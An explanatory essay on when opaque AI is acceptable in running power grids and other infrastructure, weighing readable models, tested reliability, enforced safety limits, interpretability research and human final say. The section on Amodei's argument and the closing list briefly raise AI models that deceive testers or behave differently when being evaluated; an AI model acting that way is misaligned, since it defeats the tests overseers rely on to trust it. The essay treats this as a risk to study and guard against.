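# When AI That Runs Infrastructure Can Be a Black Box

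## How AI is used to run infrastructure and what makes a decision opaque

Power grids, railways, air traffic, computer networks and large buildings all require constant small decisions. Someone has to estimate how much electricity Texas will need at six o'clock, decide which late train should wait for another, or set the temperature of the water in a cooling loop. The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure, such as a grid company or a cloud provider. Its control-room staff watch the equipment in real time and can step in.

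Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of running infrastructure, mostly through machine learning. Instead of writing a controller's rules by hand, an engineer supplies past data or a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The finished model can be very accurate even when its users, and often its builders, cannot follow why it gave a particular output. Such a model is called a black box. This is a more serious problem in infrastructure than in most fields because faults spread. When a power line disconnects, for example, its current shifts to neighbouring lines.

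AI is still fairly uncommon in live grid operation. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites survey figures from the International Energy Agency, in which 70 percent of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, and 23 percent used it in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how engineers ordinarily work and what AI would change. When a line is heading for an overload, engineers think of a remedy, such as rerouting the current or asking one power station to produce less and another more. They test it in a simulation and try other remedies until one works.

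### From forecasts to circuit breakers

Uses of AI in infrastructure differ in how directly they affect equipment. Forecasting is the least direct, followed by advising staff, optimising schedules and setting control values. Tripping equipment, which means disconnecting it automatically in an emergency, is the most direct.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load, uses two forecasting tools, described in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold. The other predicts the power draw of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption at short notice. The tools retrain seven models daily on the previous ten days of data, average their outputs, and refresh the result every hour. An eighth model, a neural network, adds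 a forecast for some extreme weather.

In a typical week, the battery forecast was off by 6.2 percent on average and the flexible-load forecast by 6.6 percent. But the flexible-load error rose to 16 percent, or about 450 megawatts, between four and seven in the evening. An operator can tell from this record when to be wary of the forecast, without looking inside any of the models, but can't tell why the error rises.

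The clearest case of AI that advises staff is at California's grid operator, CAISO, which has to review every request to take a power station or line out of service. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a pilot that would apply large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to requests for planned maintenance. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, grid staff in July 2025 were separately testing four agents (language-model programs that each do one part of the job) because such systems can hallucinate, or produce fluent but unfounded statements.

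Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, which covers a 2026 industry panel, reports that the agents have since gone into production. CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the agents work through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. They check the modelling and market impact and compare each request with past ones, and human reviewers keep the final say. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the company that built the agents, and the results he gives are mostly times saved. A cautious operator would most want to know how often the agents miss problems, but he gives no rate for this.

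Optimising a schedule means choosing which power stations run, or which computer runs which job, at the lowest cost that respects every limit. On a grid this calculation is slow, so ERCOT restricts the number of cases it studies in real time, and it lists machine learning as a possible way to speed up the work. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes neural networks that researchers have trained to imitate the slow solver. In some designs a network proposes a solution and a conventional physics calculation checks it. Deployment has gone further in computing, where Google has scheduled jobs across its clusters using a formula that an AI system discovered.

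When an AI system sets control values, it picks a number, such as a voltage, a battery's charging rate or the temperature of chilled water, and the equipment follows it. Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres. Grid operators are more hesitant. Researchers have studied dispatching batteries and switching lines with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, but Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained system could violate the grid's limits. They do cite one live case, at the utility Entergy Louisiana, where the trade press reports that an AI system using smart-meter data has prevented 536 outages. The description mixes crews replacing worn transformers with automatic rerouting of power, so it is hard to tell how much the system does by itself.

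Emergency tripping leaves the least time for a decision. Traditionally, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker when it measures a fault. An AI version might cut power to a line that is sparking in dry grass, or disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has researched real-time emergency control by deep reinforcement learning under the name HADREC, but that is a long way from a relay in a substation. A missed trip can start a wildfire, and a false trip can black out a town or set off further disconnections.

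Stewart and colleagues ranked some of these uses by how bad the consequences would be if someone tampered with the model or its data, or if it went wrong in a similar way. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest and autonomous grid control highest. They also rated the consequences of not using AI. These were moderate for autonomous control but high for fault detection, because manual methods may not keep up when many faults happen at once. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that grid operators need AI more for fault detection than for autonomous control, its riskiest use.

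### Who has the last word

How much authority people keep over a task is separate from how close the task is to the equipment. A system that *advises* leaves the action to a person, who may ignore the advice. A system that *acts under supervision* carries out the action itself, but a person must approve it first or has time to stop it. A system that *acts alone* carries out the action, and people review it later, if at all.

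In air traffic control, for example, supervisors divide airspace into sectors, which they now split or merge by hand as traffic and staffing change. Mussi and colleagues describe a planned AI system that could recommend a new layout, apply it once the supervisor consents, or apply it by itself and let people revise it afterwards. The software could be identical in all three cases.

The time available often determines which arrangement is possible. Mussi and colleagues define a "last time to decide" as the deadline for a remedy to take effect minus the time the remedy needs. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a backup generator needs 15 minutes to start, staff have five minutes to decide, which is enough to read a recommendation and perhaps to test it. If the remedy must work within a fraction of a second, nobody can approve it case by case.

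Stewart and colleagues advise that AI may send outage messages to customers automatically, but that AI controlling a transmission breaker should stay under human supervision. Supervision is easy to arrange for routine switching. When the breaker has to clear a fault almost instantly, supervision can only mean that people approve the settings beforehand and can switch the AI off.

Official authority can also differ from real authority. A forecast that looks like advice in effect controls power stations if a dispatch program uses it to adjust them without anyone checking. A reviewer with the final say over 500 requests has real authority only over those she has time to examine. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid, rail and air-traffic operators, treat the extent to which human oversight is feasible as an open question.

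### What the terms mean

A system is a *black box*, or opaque, when people can see its outputs but its users cannot follow the reasons for a given output. ERCOT's neural network for extreme weather is a fair example. It computes its forecast through a long chain of weighted sums, and someone with access to every weight would still not know why the forecast for tomorrow is high.

A *readable model* is one whose whole decision rule a trained person can inspect and follow. Researchers usually call such a model "interpretable". ERCOT's engineers give the example of a decision tree that predicts whether a transformer needs maintenance by asking a series of if-then questions about it. A random forest combines many such trees, so even if a person could read each tree, nobody could follow the whole forest. Similarly, ERCOT's battery forecast averages seven models, one of which is a decision tree,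 but the average that staff see is not the output of a readable model.

An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. SHAP, a common method, splits one prediction into a baseline plus a contribution from each input:

prediction = baseline + contribution₁ + contribution₂ + … + contributionₙ

SHAP measures the contribution of an input, such as the electricity price, by averaging how far the prediction moves when that input is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs. Software usually estimates this average because there are too many orders to compute. In an invented example, a model forecasts 3,100 megawatts of flexible load against a baseline of 2,800, and SHAP assigns +250 to a low price and +50 to the hour of day. These contributions add up exactly to the 300-megawatt difference, but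 they do not describe the steps by which the model reached 3,100. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model around a single prediction, and that model may fit poorly on a different day. ERCOT expects such techniques to be important but does not report using them yet.

An explanation can also be a sentence. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a control system might display a message that it adjusted a voltage regulator because high load had pushed the voltage past its threshold. An engineer may have reasoned exactly this way, but the message may not describe what the controller computed.

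*Full interpretability* is a much stricter standard that requires an account of a model's internal workings complete enough to predict its behaviour on any input. A basic overcurrent relay meets this standard because two settings, a current and a delay, determine what a working relay will do in every case. For the language models in California's outage review, full interpretability would mean being able to predict how they would assess any possible request.

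*Convergence* means that repeated calculation, training or control action settles on a stable answer. The standard grid example is power flow, the calculation of voltages and line loadings from the power entering and leaving the network. The usual program starts with a guess at the voltages, works out how far the resulting flows are from the known ones, corrects the guess and repeats. It has converged when this mismatch falls below a small tolerance. Sometimes that never happens, and the program stops without an answer.

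Opacity and failure to converge are independent, but they are easy to confuse because staff may experience both as a machine behaving strangely. A thermostat that switches heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 follows a fully transparent rule, yet it may click on and off all day. A neural network that makes one pass through its calculation always returns a number, even when the reasons for that number are obscure.

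### Understanding a decision and knowing that it is safe

Suppose a relay trips a line. The engineer can see in the log that the current exceeded the setting for longer than the delay, so she knows why the relay tripped the line. The rule is so short that she can also predict every other decision the relay will make. But the relay can be unsafe even though she understands it completely, because if somebody entered the wrong setting, it will predictably disconnect a healthy line on the next hot day.

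Suppose an AI controller takes the relay's place and sets a battery's charging rate. SHAP might help the engineer understand why the controller chose a particular rate at 2:05 without helping her predict what it would do in a storm unlike any it has encountered. If a separate device physically prevents the battery from charging faster than its rating, she knows the controller can't charge it dangerously fast, even if she doesn't know the reason for any of its choices. But the controller could still drain the battery an hour before the city needs it.

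People who call for understandable AI do not always distinguish between these. Stewart and colleagues end their advice on transparency with the slogan "no black boxes in the control room", but they ask only that staff understand, at least at a high level, why the AI recommends something, through readable models where possible or explanations added to deep ones. A deep model with an added explanation is still a black box by the definition above, so the advice allows a system that the slogan would exclude. An operator choosing a product needs to know which one to follow.

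There are good reasons to want the stricter version. Staff who can follow a recommendation have a chance of noticing that it relies on data from a broken sensor. Managers and regulators, as Mussi and colleagues point out, need to understand a model when they decide whether to allow it, and again after an accident. But requiring this understanding may reduce accuracy or speed, or rule out a useful tool. ERCOT says AI adoption has been slow partly because AI is difficult to interpret and explain. Testing, enforced limits on what the AI can do, and a fallback (a well-understood controller or procedure that takes over when the AI fails) might give an operator some of the same protection without an explanation. The disagreement is about how far these measures can replace understanding, and for which tasks.

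## Five answers to when a black box is acceptable

People have proposed roughly five answers. The first is to allow only readable models where the stakes are high. The second is to accept any system that has proved reliable, and the third is to accept any system that a simpler mechanism keeps within limits. The fourth comes from people who expect powerful models to come into use regardless, and who want researchers to learn to understand them before that happens. The fifth, which many grid bodies favor, is to have a person make the final decision. Most of the people who developed these answers were thinking about courts, hospitals or chatbots rather than infrastructure, and some of their arguments are weaker for a power grid while others are stronger.

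### Use only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) first objects to after-the-fact explanations. If an explanation matched a black box on every input, the operator could discard the black box and run the explanation instead. So an explanation that people need alongside the black box must be wrong for some inputs, and they usually can't tell which. If the explanations agree with the black box 90 percent of the time, someone looking at a single one doesn't know whether it is among the other 10 percent.

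This argument works best against an explanation that uses a simpler model to approximate the whole black box. SHAP's contributions add up to the prediction by design, so they can't disagree with it in this way. But Rudin also objects that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Her example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well. A defendant could then be told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, even though it never used race. Similarly, an explanation of a load forecast might attribute it to the hour of day when the model relied on temperature. The two usually move together, so staff would notice the error only when they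 diverged, such as on an unusually cold afternoon. Rudin would prefer to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

She also thinks operators often lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model. Many American courts use a proprietary risk score called COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. The short list also has fewer inputs that could be wrong. If each entry on a form independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. A controller that reads hundreds of sensors has a similar problem, although software can check sensors against one another, which courts apparently don't do with entries on a form.

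Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when the team read the models, noticed problems in the data and fixed them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that readable models were no less accurate than black boxes on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 datasets.

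Another argument against black boxes is that a company can profit from keeping its model secret while other people suffer from the model's errors. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google relied on a proprietary BreezoMeter model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says outsiders will never find out why. A utility's customers would be in much the same position if a vendor's controller blacked out their town.

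Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would only require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither rule forbids a black box that is measurably better, so both are milder than her title suggests. She admits that applying the stricter rule too widely could drive companies away from useful work.

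The hard cases are those where the black box really is better. INSEAD Knowledge says a black box may be the only feasible option for images, audio and video, which would include a camera that looks for damaged insulators. Readable models also take skilled work to build, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack analysts who can do it. She replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed high-stakes model, that designers can build some readability even into image models, and that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience covers healthcare, criminal justice, finance and energy reliability, but most of her examples involve scoring a person or a piece of equipment, with time to refine the model. Her experience is therefore weaker evidence about a controller that must act on a whole network within seconds.

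### Trust a system that has proved reliable

Medical ethicists who defend opaque AI argue that where people know little about causes, careful testing of results is worth more than an explanation. They draw on cases like aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and lithium, which psychiatrists have used to steady moods for half a century although they still aren't sure why it works. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught.

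These ethicists want regulators to approve an AI system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition, after a trial comparing it with current practice and with audits afterwards. A well-known case shows why the task matters. Researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Critics of black boxes say a doctor who could read the model would have spotted the asthma rule and removed it. Defenders say the ranking correctly predicted who dies under usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care.

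The same problem exists on a power grid. A model trained on past data might rate a line as low-risk because staff have always taken load off it early on hot days. If the operator relied on that rating and stopped reducing the load early, the line could overload. The defenders are right that a trial of the exact use would catch this. But somebody first has to notice that the two uses differ, which is easier when the model is readable.

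The usual starting point for a general theory of this kind of trust is Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018), which is about computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step of its justification. Any large simulation is opaque in this sense because it has too many steps. If people had to check them all, nobody could justifiably believe the results. They therefore borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

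It would be a mistake to read this as "trust whatever has a good record". A record is only one of the four grounds for reliability that Durán and Formanek accept:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements. They consider these among the strongest grounds.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that survive across differently built models. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individuals and the other following whole populations, agreed closely on when infections would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people would be affected.
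- A history of successes and failures shows which techniques have worked before.
- Expert judgement also counts, though by itself it is rather weak.

They add that people need reasons to think each of these checks is reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

A learned system has less of this support than a simulation. A power-flow program solves known equations, so an engineer can verify it against them. A neural network trained on past data to forecast demand has no such equations. An engineer can confirm that the software runs the network correctly, but not from that whether the network forecasts well. (Networks that imitate a slow solver are an exception, since engineers can compare their answers with the solver's.) Agreement between models is also less reassuring when they share their data. ERCOT averages seven forecasting models but trains them all on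 the same ten days, so unusual conditions on those days could skew all seven.

The most serious worry is that reliability may not carry over to new conditions. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model generalises, meaning that it still works on patients unlike those in its training data. Defenders of tested black boxes can reply that testers should look for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down and forbid use in those conditions. This is sensible, but it works only for conditions that the testers think of and can reproduce.

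### The charge of a double standard

People often demand much fuller explanations from machines than from each other. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) point out that judges give reasons for their rulings, but these may not be what moved them, since people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing respectable ones afterwards. Appeal courts also rarely reopen a trial judge's impression of a witness. We don't expect judges to explain what happened in their brains, so Zerilli and colleagues think it unreasonable to insist on the inner workings of an algorithm. They would accept the sort of reasons people give, such as which factors counted and how heavily. How much transparency to demand should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

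Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Both premises look doubtful in a control room. An engineer's account of her decision may be partly invented, but her colleagues have had similar training, can ask follow-up questions and can roughly predict what she would do in a new case. Even if she were as opaque as the AI, that might only mean utilities should worry about both. They already have a safeguard against human opacity. As Mussi and colleagues describe, engineers test a remedy in a simulation before they use it. This check doesn't depend on knowing where the idea came from. A fair comparison would put the AI's proposal through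 the same check.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for some situations. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be right if it became considerably more accurate and less biased than people. They are less persuaded by the argument that one algorithm can affect millions of people, because a supreme court's rulings also bind everybody, and high stakes call for high standards whether a person or an algorithm decides.

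The comparison with courts, though, leaves out the risk that identical controllers on a grid will fail together. If a utility installs the same controller in 500 substations, any flaw will be in all 500, and they may all make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas 500 people would make somewhat different mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues could say that this only raises the stakes, which seems fair, but in practice higher stakes mean holding the machines to the stricter standard.

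### Put the black box inside enforced limits

Safety engineers tend to assume that a complicated component will eventually fail, and they design the system to survive the failure. One traditional precaution in software is diversity, in which several teams write different versions of a program in the hope that they won't all fail together. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) asks whether diversity makes software robust, and examines how reliability depends on complexity and on the resources available for development. Resources matter because a company that splits a fixed budget among three complicated versions can spend only a third as much on testing each.

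Sha instead proposes a form of "forward recovery", in which the complicated software runs the system and something much simpler brings the system back to safety when that software errs. "Forward" means that the system moves from the bad state to a safe one, rather than returning to a saved earlier state. This suits physical equipment such as a grid, where what has already happened can't be undone.

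Sha was writing before modern deep learning, but the idea applies easily to AI because the recovery doesn't depend on why the complicated part failed. For example, an AI system might set the cooling in a data centre, with an ordinary thermostat taking over whenever a room reaches 30 degrees. The operator needs to understand the thermostat, the switch and how quickly the room heats up, but not the AI. This protection also has an advantage over a good track record, because the switch works just as well on a day unlike any in the training data.

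But somebody has to know in advance what to forbid. In a coupled system, devices can cause a problem together even when each stays within its own limit. For example, if the controllers of 10,000 home batteries all respond to the same price drop by starting to charge at once, the batteries could overload the local network even though each charges at a permitted rate.

Safety engineers can respond by limiting the shared quantity, here the current in the local line. That works if the operator can measure the current and act before the line overheats. But the simple mechanism then has to cover more of the network, which makes it less simple, and a cautious limit can lose much of the benefit of using AI. How much engineers can guarantee this way, and for which systems, is largely a technical question. If they can guarantee enough, opacity becomes mostly a problem of efficiency and maintenance.

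### Understand powerful models before relying on them

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argues that nobody can halt AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things happen. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, wants researchers to learn to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

Nobody designs the inner workings of a large language model, so its developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Amodei notes that this already keeps AI out of many safety-critical settings, because a few mistakes there could do great harm and nobody can put firm bounds on a model's errors. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's faults before release.

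Amodei also argues that a model's behaviour in a test is poor evidence of whether it might deceive people. He compares such a test to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. If he is right, a good record could mean little for the systems that people most need to trust. A small network that forecasts demand may be wrong, but there is little reason to suspect it of hiding anything, so this concern seems much more relevant to language-model agents, like the ones that review outages in California.

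In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that a reliable scan was five to ten years away. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

His conclusion is less strict than this sounds. He opposed a legal requirement to scan models because the methods were too immature, and asked for companies to disclose their safety practices instead. He thinks every partial advance helps. His argument is mostly about what researchers should hurry to do, so it offers only limited guidance to an operator deciding whether to install a particular system this year. He also openly states a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped that interpretability would give it an advantage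 in industries that value explanations.

Even if nobody can stop AI in general, a grid company can decline to connect it to a circuit breaker. But California's outage agents are already in production, so keeping AI disconnected from breakers doesn't keep language models out of the control room.

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge, suggests that explainability may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, and that people may not be able to expect an explanation for every prediction a very large model makes. He finds this less alarming than it sounds, because models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect. Amodei could reply that a scan doesn't have to explain every prediction, just as a doctor can find a tumour on an MRI without understanding the whole body. But a scan that finds most faults still misses some,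 and the operator would need to know what kind it misses.

### Give a person the last word

Grid bodies more often ask for human control, for example over transmission breakers or outage requests, than for full interpretability. Besides caution, a reason for this is that control-room staff know things that aren't in the data, such as that a repair crew is running late or that a hospital is already on its backup generator.

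To combine such knowledge with a recommendation, they have to know what the recommendation already includes. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to add it, and many judges may not realise that it is missing. A grid supervisor who reads "reduce the flow on this line" has the same difficulty if there is a fire nearby. If she doesn't know whether the AI system has already allowed for the fire, she may count it twice or not at all. A list of the inputs would help her more than a long account of the computation, which suggests that "enough understanding" can be fairly modest.

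*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments in medicine, reaches a similar position. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Giving a person the final decision does little good if she has no time to consider it, and a team that rechecked everything California's outage agents do would lose most of the time the agents save. It is also uncertain whether an explanation helps staff catch bad recommendations or just makes staff more willing to accept them.

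When there is too little time for a person to approve each action, defenders of human control can propose that she approve the settings in advance, as grid operators already do with protective relays. She then needs to know when the system is reliable rather than why it took a particular action, since it acts before she could read the reason. To judge its reliability, she has to depend on tests and limits.

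### Whether the medical analogy carries over

The argument from aspirin and lithium assumes that a trial can establish reliability without an explanation. A drug trial can do this because it involves many patients who are nearly independent. If the drug harms one of them, the others don't get worse (infectious diseases are an exception). A grid is a single coupled system, and this makes the evidence thinner in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose there are *n* sites and the outcomes at any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. For estimating an average, they are worth only this many independent sites:

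effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A thousand uncorrelated patients count as a thousand independent observations, but a thousand substations with a correlation of 0.1 count as only about ten, and adding more never raises the number above ten. The 0.1 is invented, but weather, prices and shared lines all push the true correlation above zero.

A fair comparison group is also hard to find. If a utility gives an AI controller to half of its substations and the AI raises the voltage at one, the voltage may also rise at a neighboring substation in the comparison group. Operators most fear a blackout that spreads, but one may not happen during the trial, so good average performance could reveal almost nothing about that risk.

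A drug also stays the same after approval, but ERCOT retrains its forecasting models every day, so yesterday's record is for slightly different models. Durán and Formanek's approach partly solves this problem, because an operator can treat the whole retraining procedure as the process and keep a record for that.

The analogy has a deeper weakness. The medical ethicists accept opacity because doctors know so little about causes, and they contrast medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand. Physically, a grid is much more like the bridge. Engineers know the equations that govern its voltages and flows, so the excuse for doing without an explanation is weaker. But the same equations let them build a simulator and test an unexplained controller on thousands of storms. No drug company can simulate patients nearly as accurately.

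The medical analogy therefore fits some tasks better than others. Demand for electricity is about as poorly understood as many diseases, and a forecaster can check a new result every hour, so it makes sense to trust a well-tested black box to predict it. Cooling systems in separate buildings are nearly as independent as separate patients, so a company with 200 of them could run a proper trial. The analogy is weakest for a controller that switches lines on a shared network, where one mistake can affect every other result.

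### What the five answers turn on

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much explanation people deserve after a blackout, but most of it is about facts, which may differ from one task to another.

- Does a readable model do as well as the black box on this task? If it does, Rudin's rule costs almost nothing and even a defender of tested black boxes has little reason to object.
- Do after-the-fact explanations describe what the model really computed? Rudin expects them to fail at this. Grid bodies that accept explanations in place of readable models need them to be accurate enough for the decision at hand.
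- How well does past performance predict behaviour in conditions that the system hasn't met? The case for trusting a tested black box depends on this more than on anything else. It is weakest for rare failures that spread, and for any model that might behave differently when people are testing it.
- Can engineers list the dangerous states in advance, detect them in time and still have a safe action left? Where they can, an operator can tolerate a great deal of opacity. Where they can't, a limit may protect each device and still lose the network.
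- Will researchers be able to find most of the serious faults inside a large model, and will they manage it before operators depend on such models? Amodei is betting on the first and worried about the second, while Sarkar doubts that explanation will ever keep up.
- With the time and information they really have, do staff stop more bad actions than good ones? If they don't, giving them the last word can make the system less safe, even though somebody is officially in charge.

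## Why a learned system's decisions are hard to explain

Control-room staff already rely on programs whose calculations nobody could follow by hand, so AI may only add to a familiar problem. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment (a company keeps a model secret), technical illiteracy (the people using it lack the expertise to read it) and cognitive mismatch (its computation does not resemble the way people reason). An operator can reduce secrecy with a better contract and lack of expertise with training, but the mismatch is harder to remove.

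### Secrecy and lack of expertise

Even a three-line rule can be opaque to the buyer if the vendor keeps it secret. Stewart and colleagues note that well-resourced utilities may build their own AI, while smaller ones often buy tools with a model already built in. Smaller utilities also tend to lack the bargaining power to make a provider change its product. A model that the vendor's engineers can read could therefore still be a black box to the utility that depends on it.

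Disclosure only helps people who can understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users without the right skills. Suppliers have a similar gap. A useful tool requires knowledge of both utilities and AI, but according to Stewart and colleagues, some suppliers know utilities and are adding AI to their products, while others know AI and see an opportunity in utilities.

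Some systems are opaque only to their users and to the people whose data they process. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity". It is older than machine learning, and somebody still understands the system. With machine learning, even the experts can't really explain the outcome.

### How the computation departs from human reasoning

Burrell attributed this last difficulty to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". It comes from the number of inputs, how a network stores what it has learned, and what training rewards.

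Suppose a load forecast adds 40 megawatts for every degree above 25 and subtracts 200 on Sundays. An engineer can read each effect separately, even if there are 50 of them. But heat probably matters less on a Sunday, when offices are closed, and a good model will allow for that, so she has to consider inputs together. Fifty inputs form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a neural network can use any of these combinations. She can no longer say how a hot afternoon changes the forecast without also specifying the day, the price, the humidity and other inputs.

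A neural network combines its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function *σ*, such as a threshold:

unit output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Anyone with a network's weights and enough patience could do the arithmetic that produces its output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But people generally lack an interpretation that connects the parts of the network's formula to things in the world, which they need in order to understand how those parts contribute to the output.

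One reason is that a network can spread a single quantity over several units. Suppose one unit computes heat plus price and another computes heat minus price. Neither unit measures heat alone, but their sum is twice the heat, so the next layer can still use it. This is easy to work out with two units, but with thousands of units and thresholds between the layers, an engineer who examines one unit may find only a mixture that has no name. Researchers who study model internals are trying to separate such mixtures.

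Training gives a network no reason to avoid them. As Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, training aims only to reduce the average error on past data, and developers usually accept the network if it also does well on data they held back. For a load forecast, that error might be:

average error = (1/N) × Σ (forecastᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The training formula rewards forecasts for being close to the actual load, so a network that relies on temperature and one that relies on the hour of day will score equally well if their forecasts are equally close. Developers can add a term that rewards simplicity, and some readable models are made this way, but ordinary training does not reward a network for basing its forecasts on reasons an engineer would recognise.

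It is less clear whether the training itself is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the procedure as transparent, since students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. Stein and Raidl reply, in effect, that knowing the procedure isn't enough to understand how the weights develop. They compare training to complex systems in nature, where a small initial difference can lead to a very different result. If a ball is balanced on the ridge of a roof, for example, a slight push decides which side it rolls down. A network's starting weights can matter in a similar way, and so can the order of its training data. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* observes that different data points will influence two identical copies of a network if developers train them on the same data in a different order.

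Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing this sensitivity would fundamentally change how networks learn. They argue from an analogy rather than a proof, so the conclusion is tentative. Because of this sensitivity, an operator that retrains a network every day might find that today's network treats a heatwave differently from yesterday's, even though nothing relevant has changed on the grid. An engineer who looked for a physical reason for the difference wouldn't find one.

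### A readable rule can look arbitrary too

Decisions made without AI can also be baffling. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) and has two 100 MW generators. Generator A costs $30.00 per megawatt-hour and generator B costs $30.01. The operator's rule is to use the cheaper generator first, so A supplies the whole town. Then a rise in fuel prices pushes A's cost to $30.02. Under the same rule, B now supplies the whole town.

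A's output has fallen from 100 MW to zero because of a price change of less than a tenth of one percent. The switch saves one dollar an hour, since B costs $3,001 and A would have cost $3,002. If the generators are at opposite ends of the region, the flows on the lines between them also change. A person who knows the rule and the two prices could have predicted the switch and can explain it in a sentence, but it looks like a malfunction to someone watching only the output.

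On a real grid, operators must also account for the cost of starting a generator and the hours it must then keep running. These make such abrupt switches less common but the calculation much harder. Grid engineers call this scheduling problem unit commitment. *Solver Choice in the SEM*, a presentation from SEMO, the Irish electricity market operator, shows how the possibilities multiply. One generator has 16 possible on-off patterns over four periods, and two have 16 × 16, or 256. By the same arithmetic, 276 generators over 24 hours have 2⁶⁶²⁴ patterns, a number with almost 2,000 digits, although the operating rules exclude most of them.

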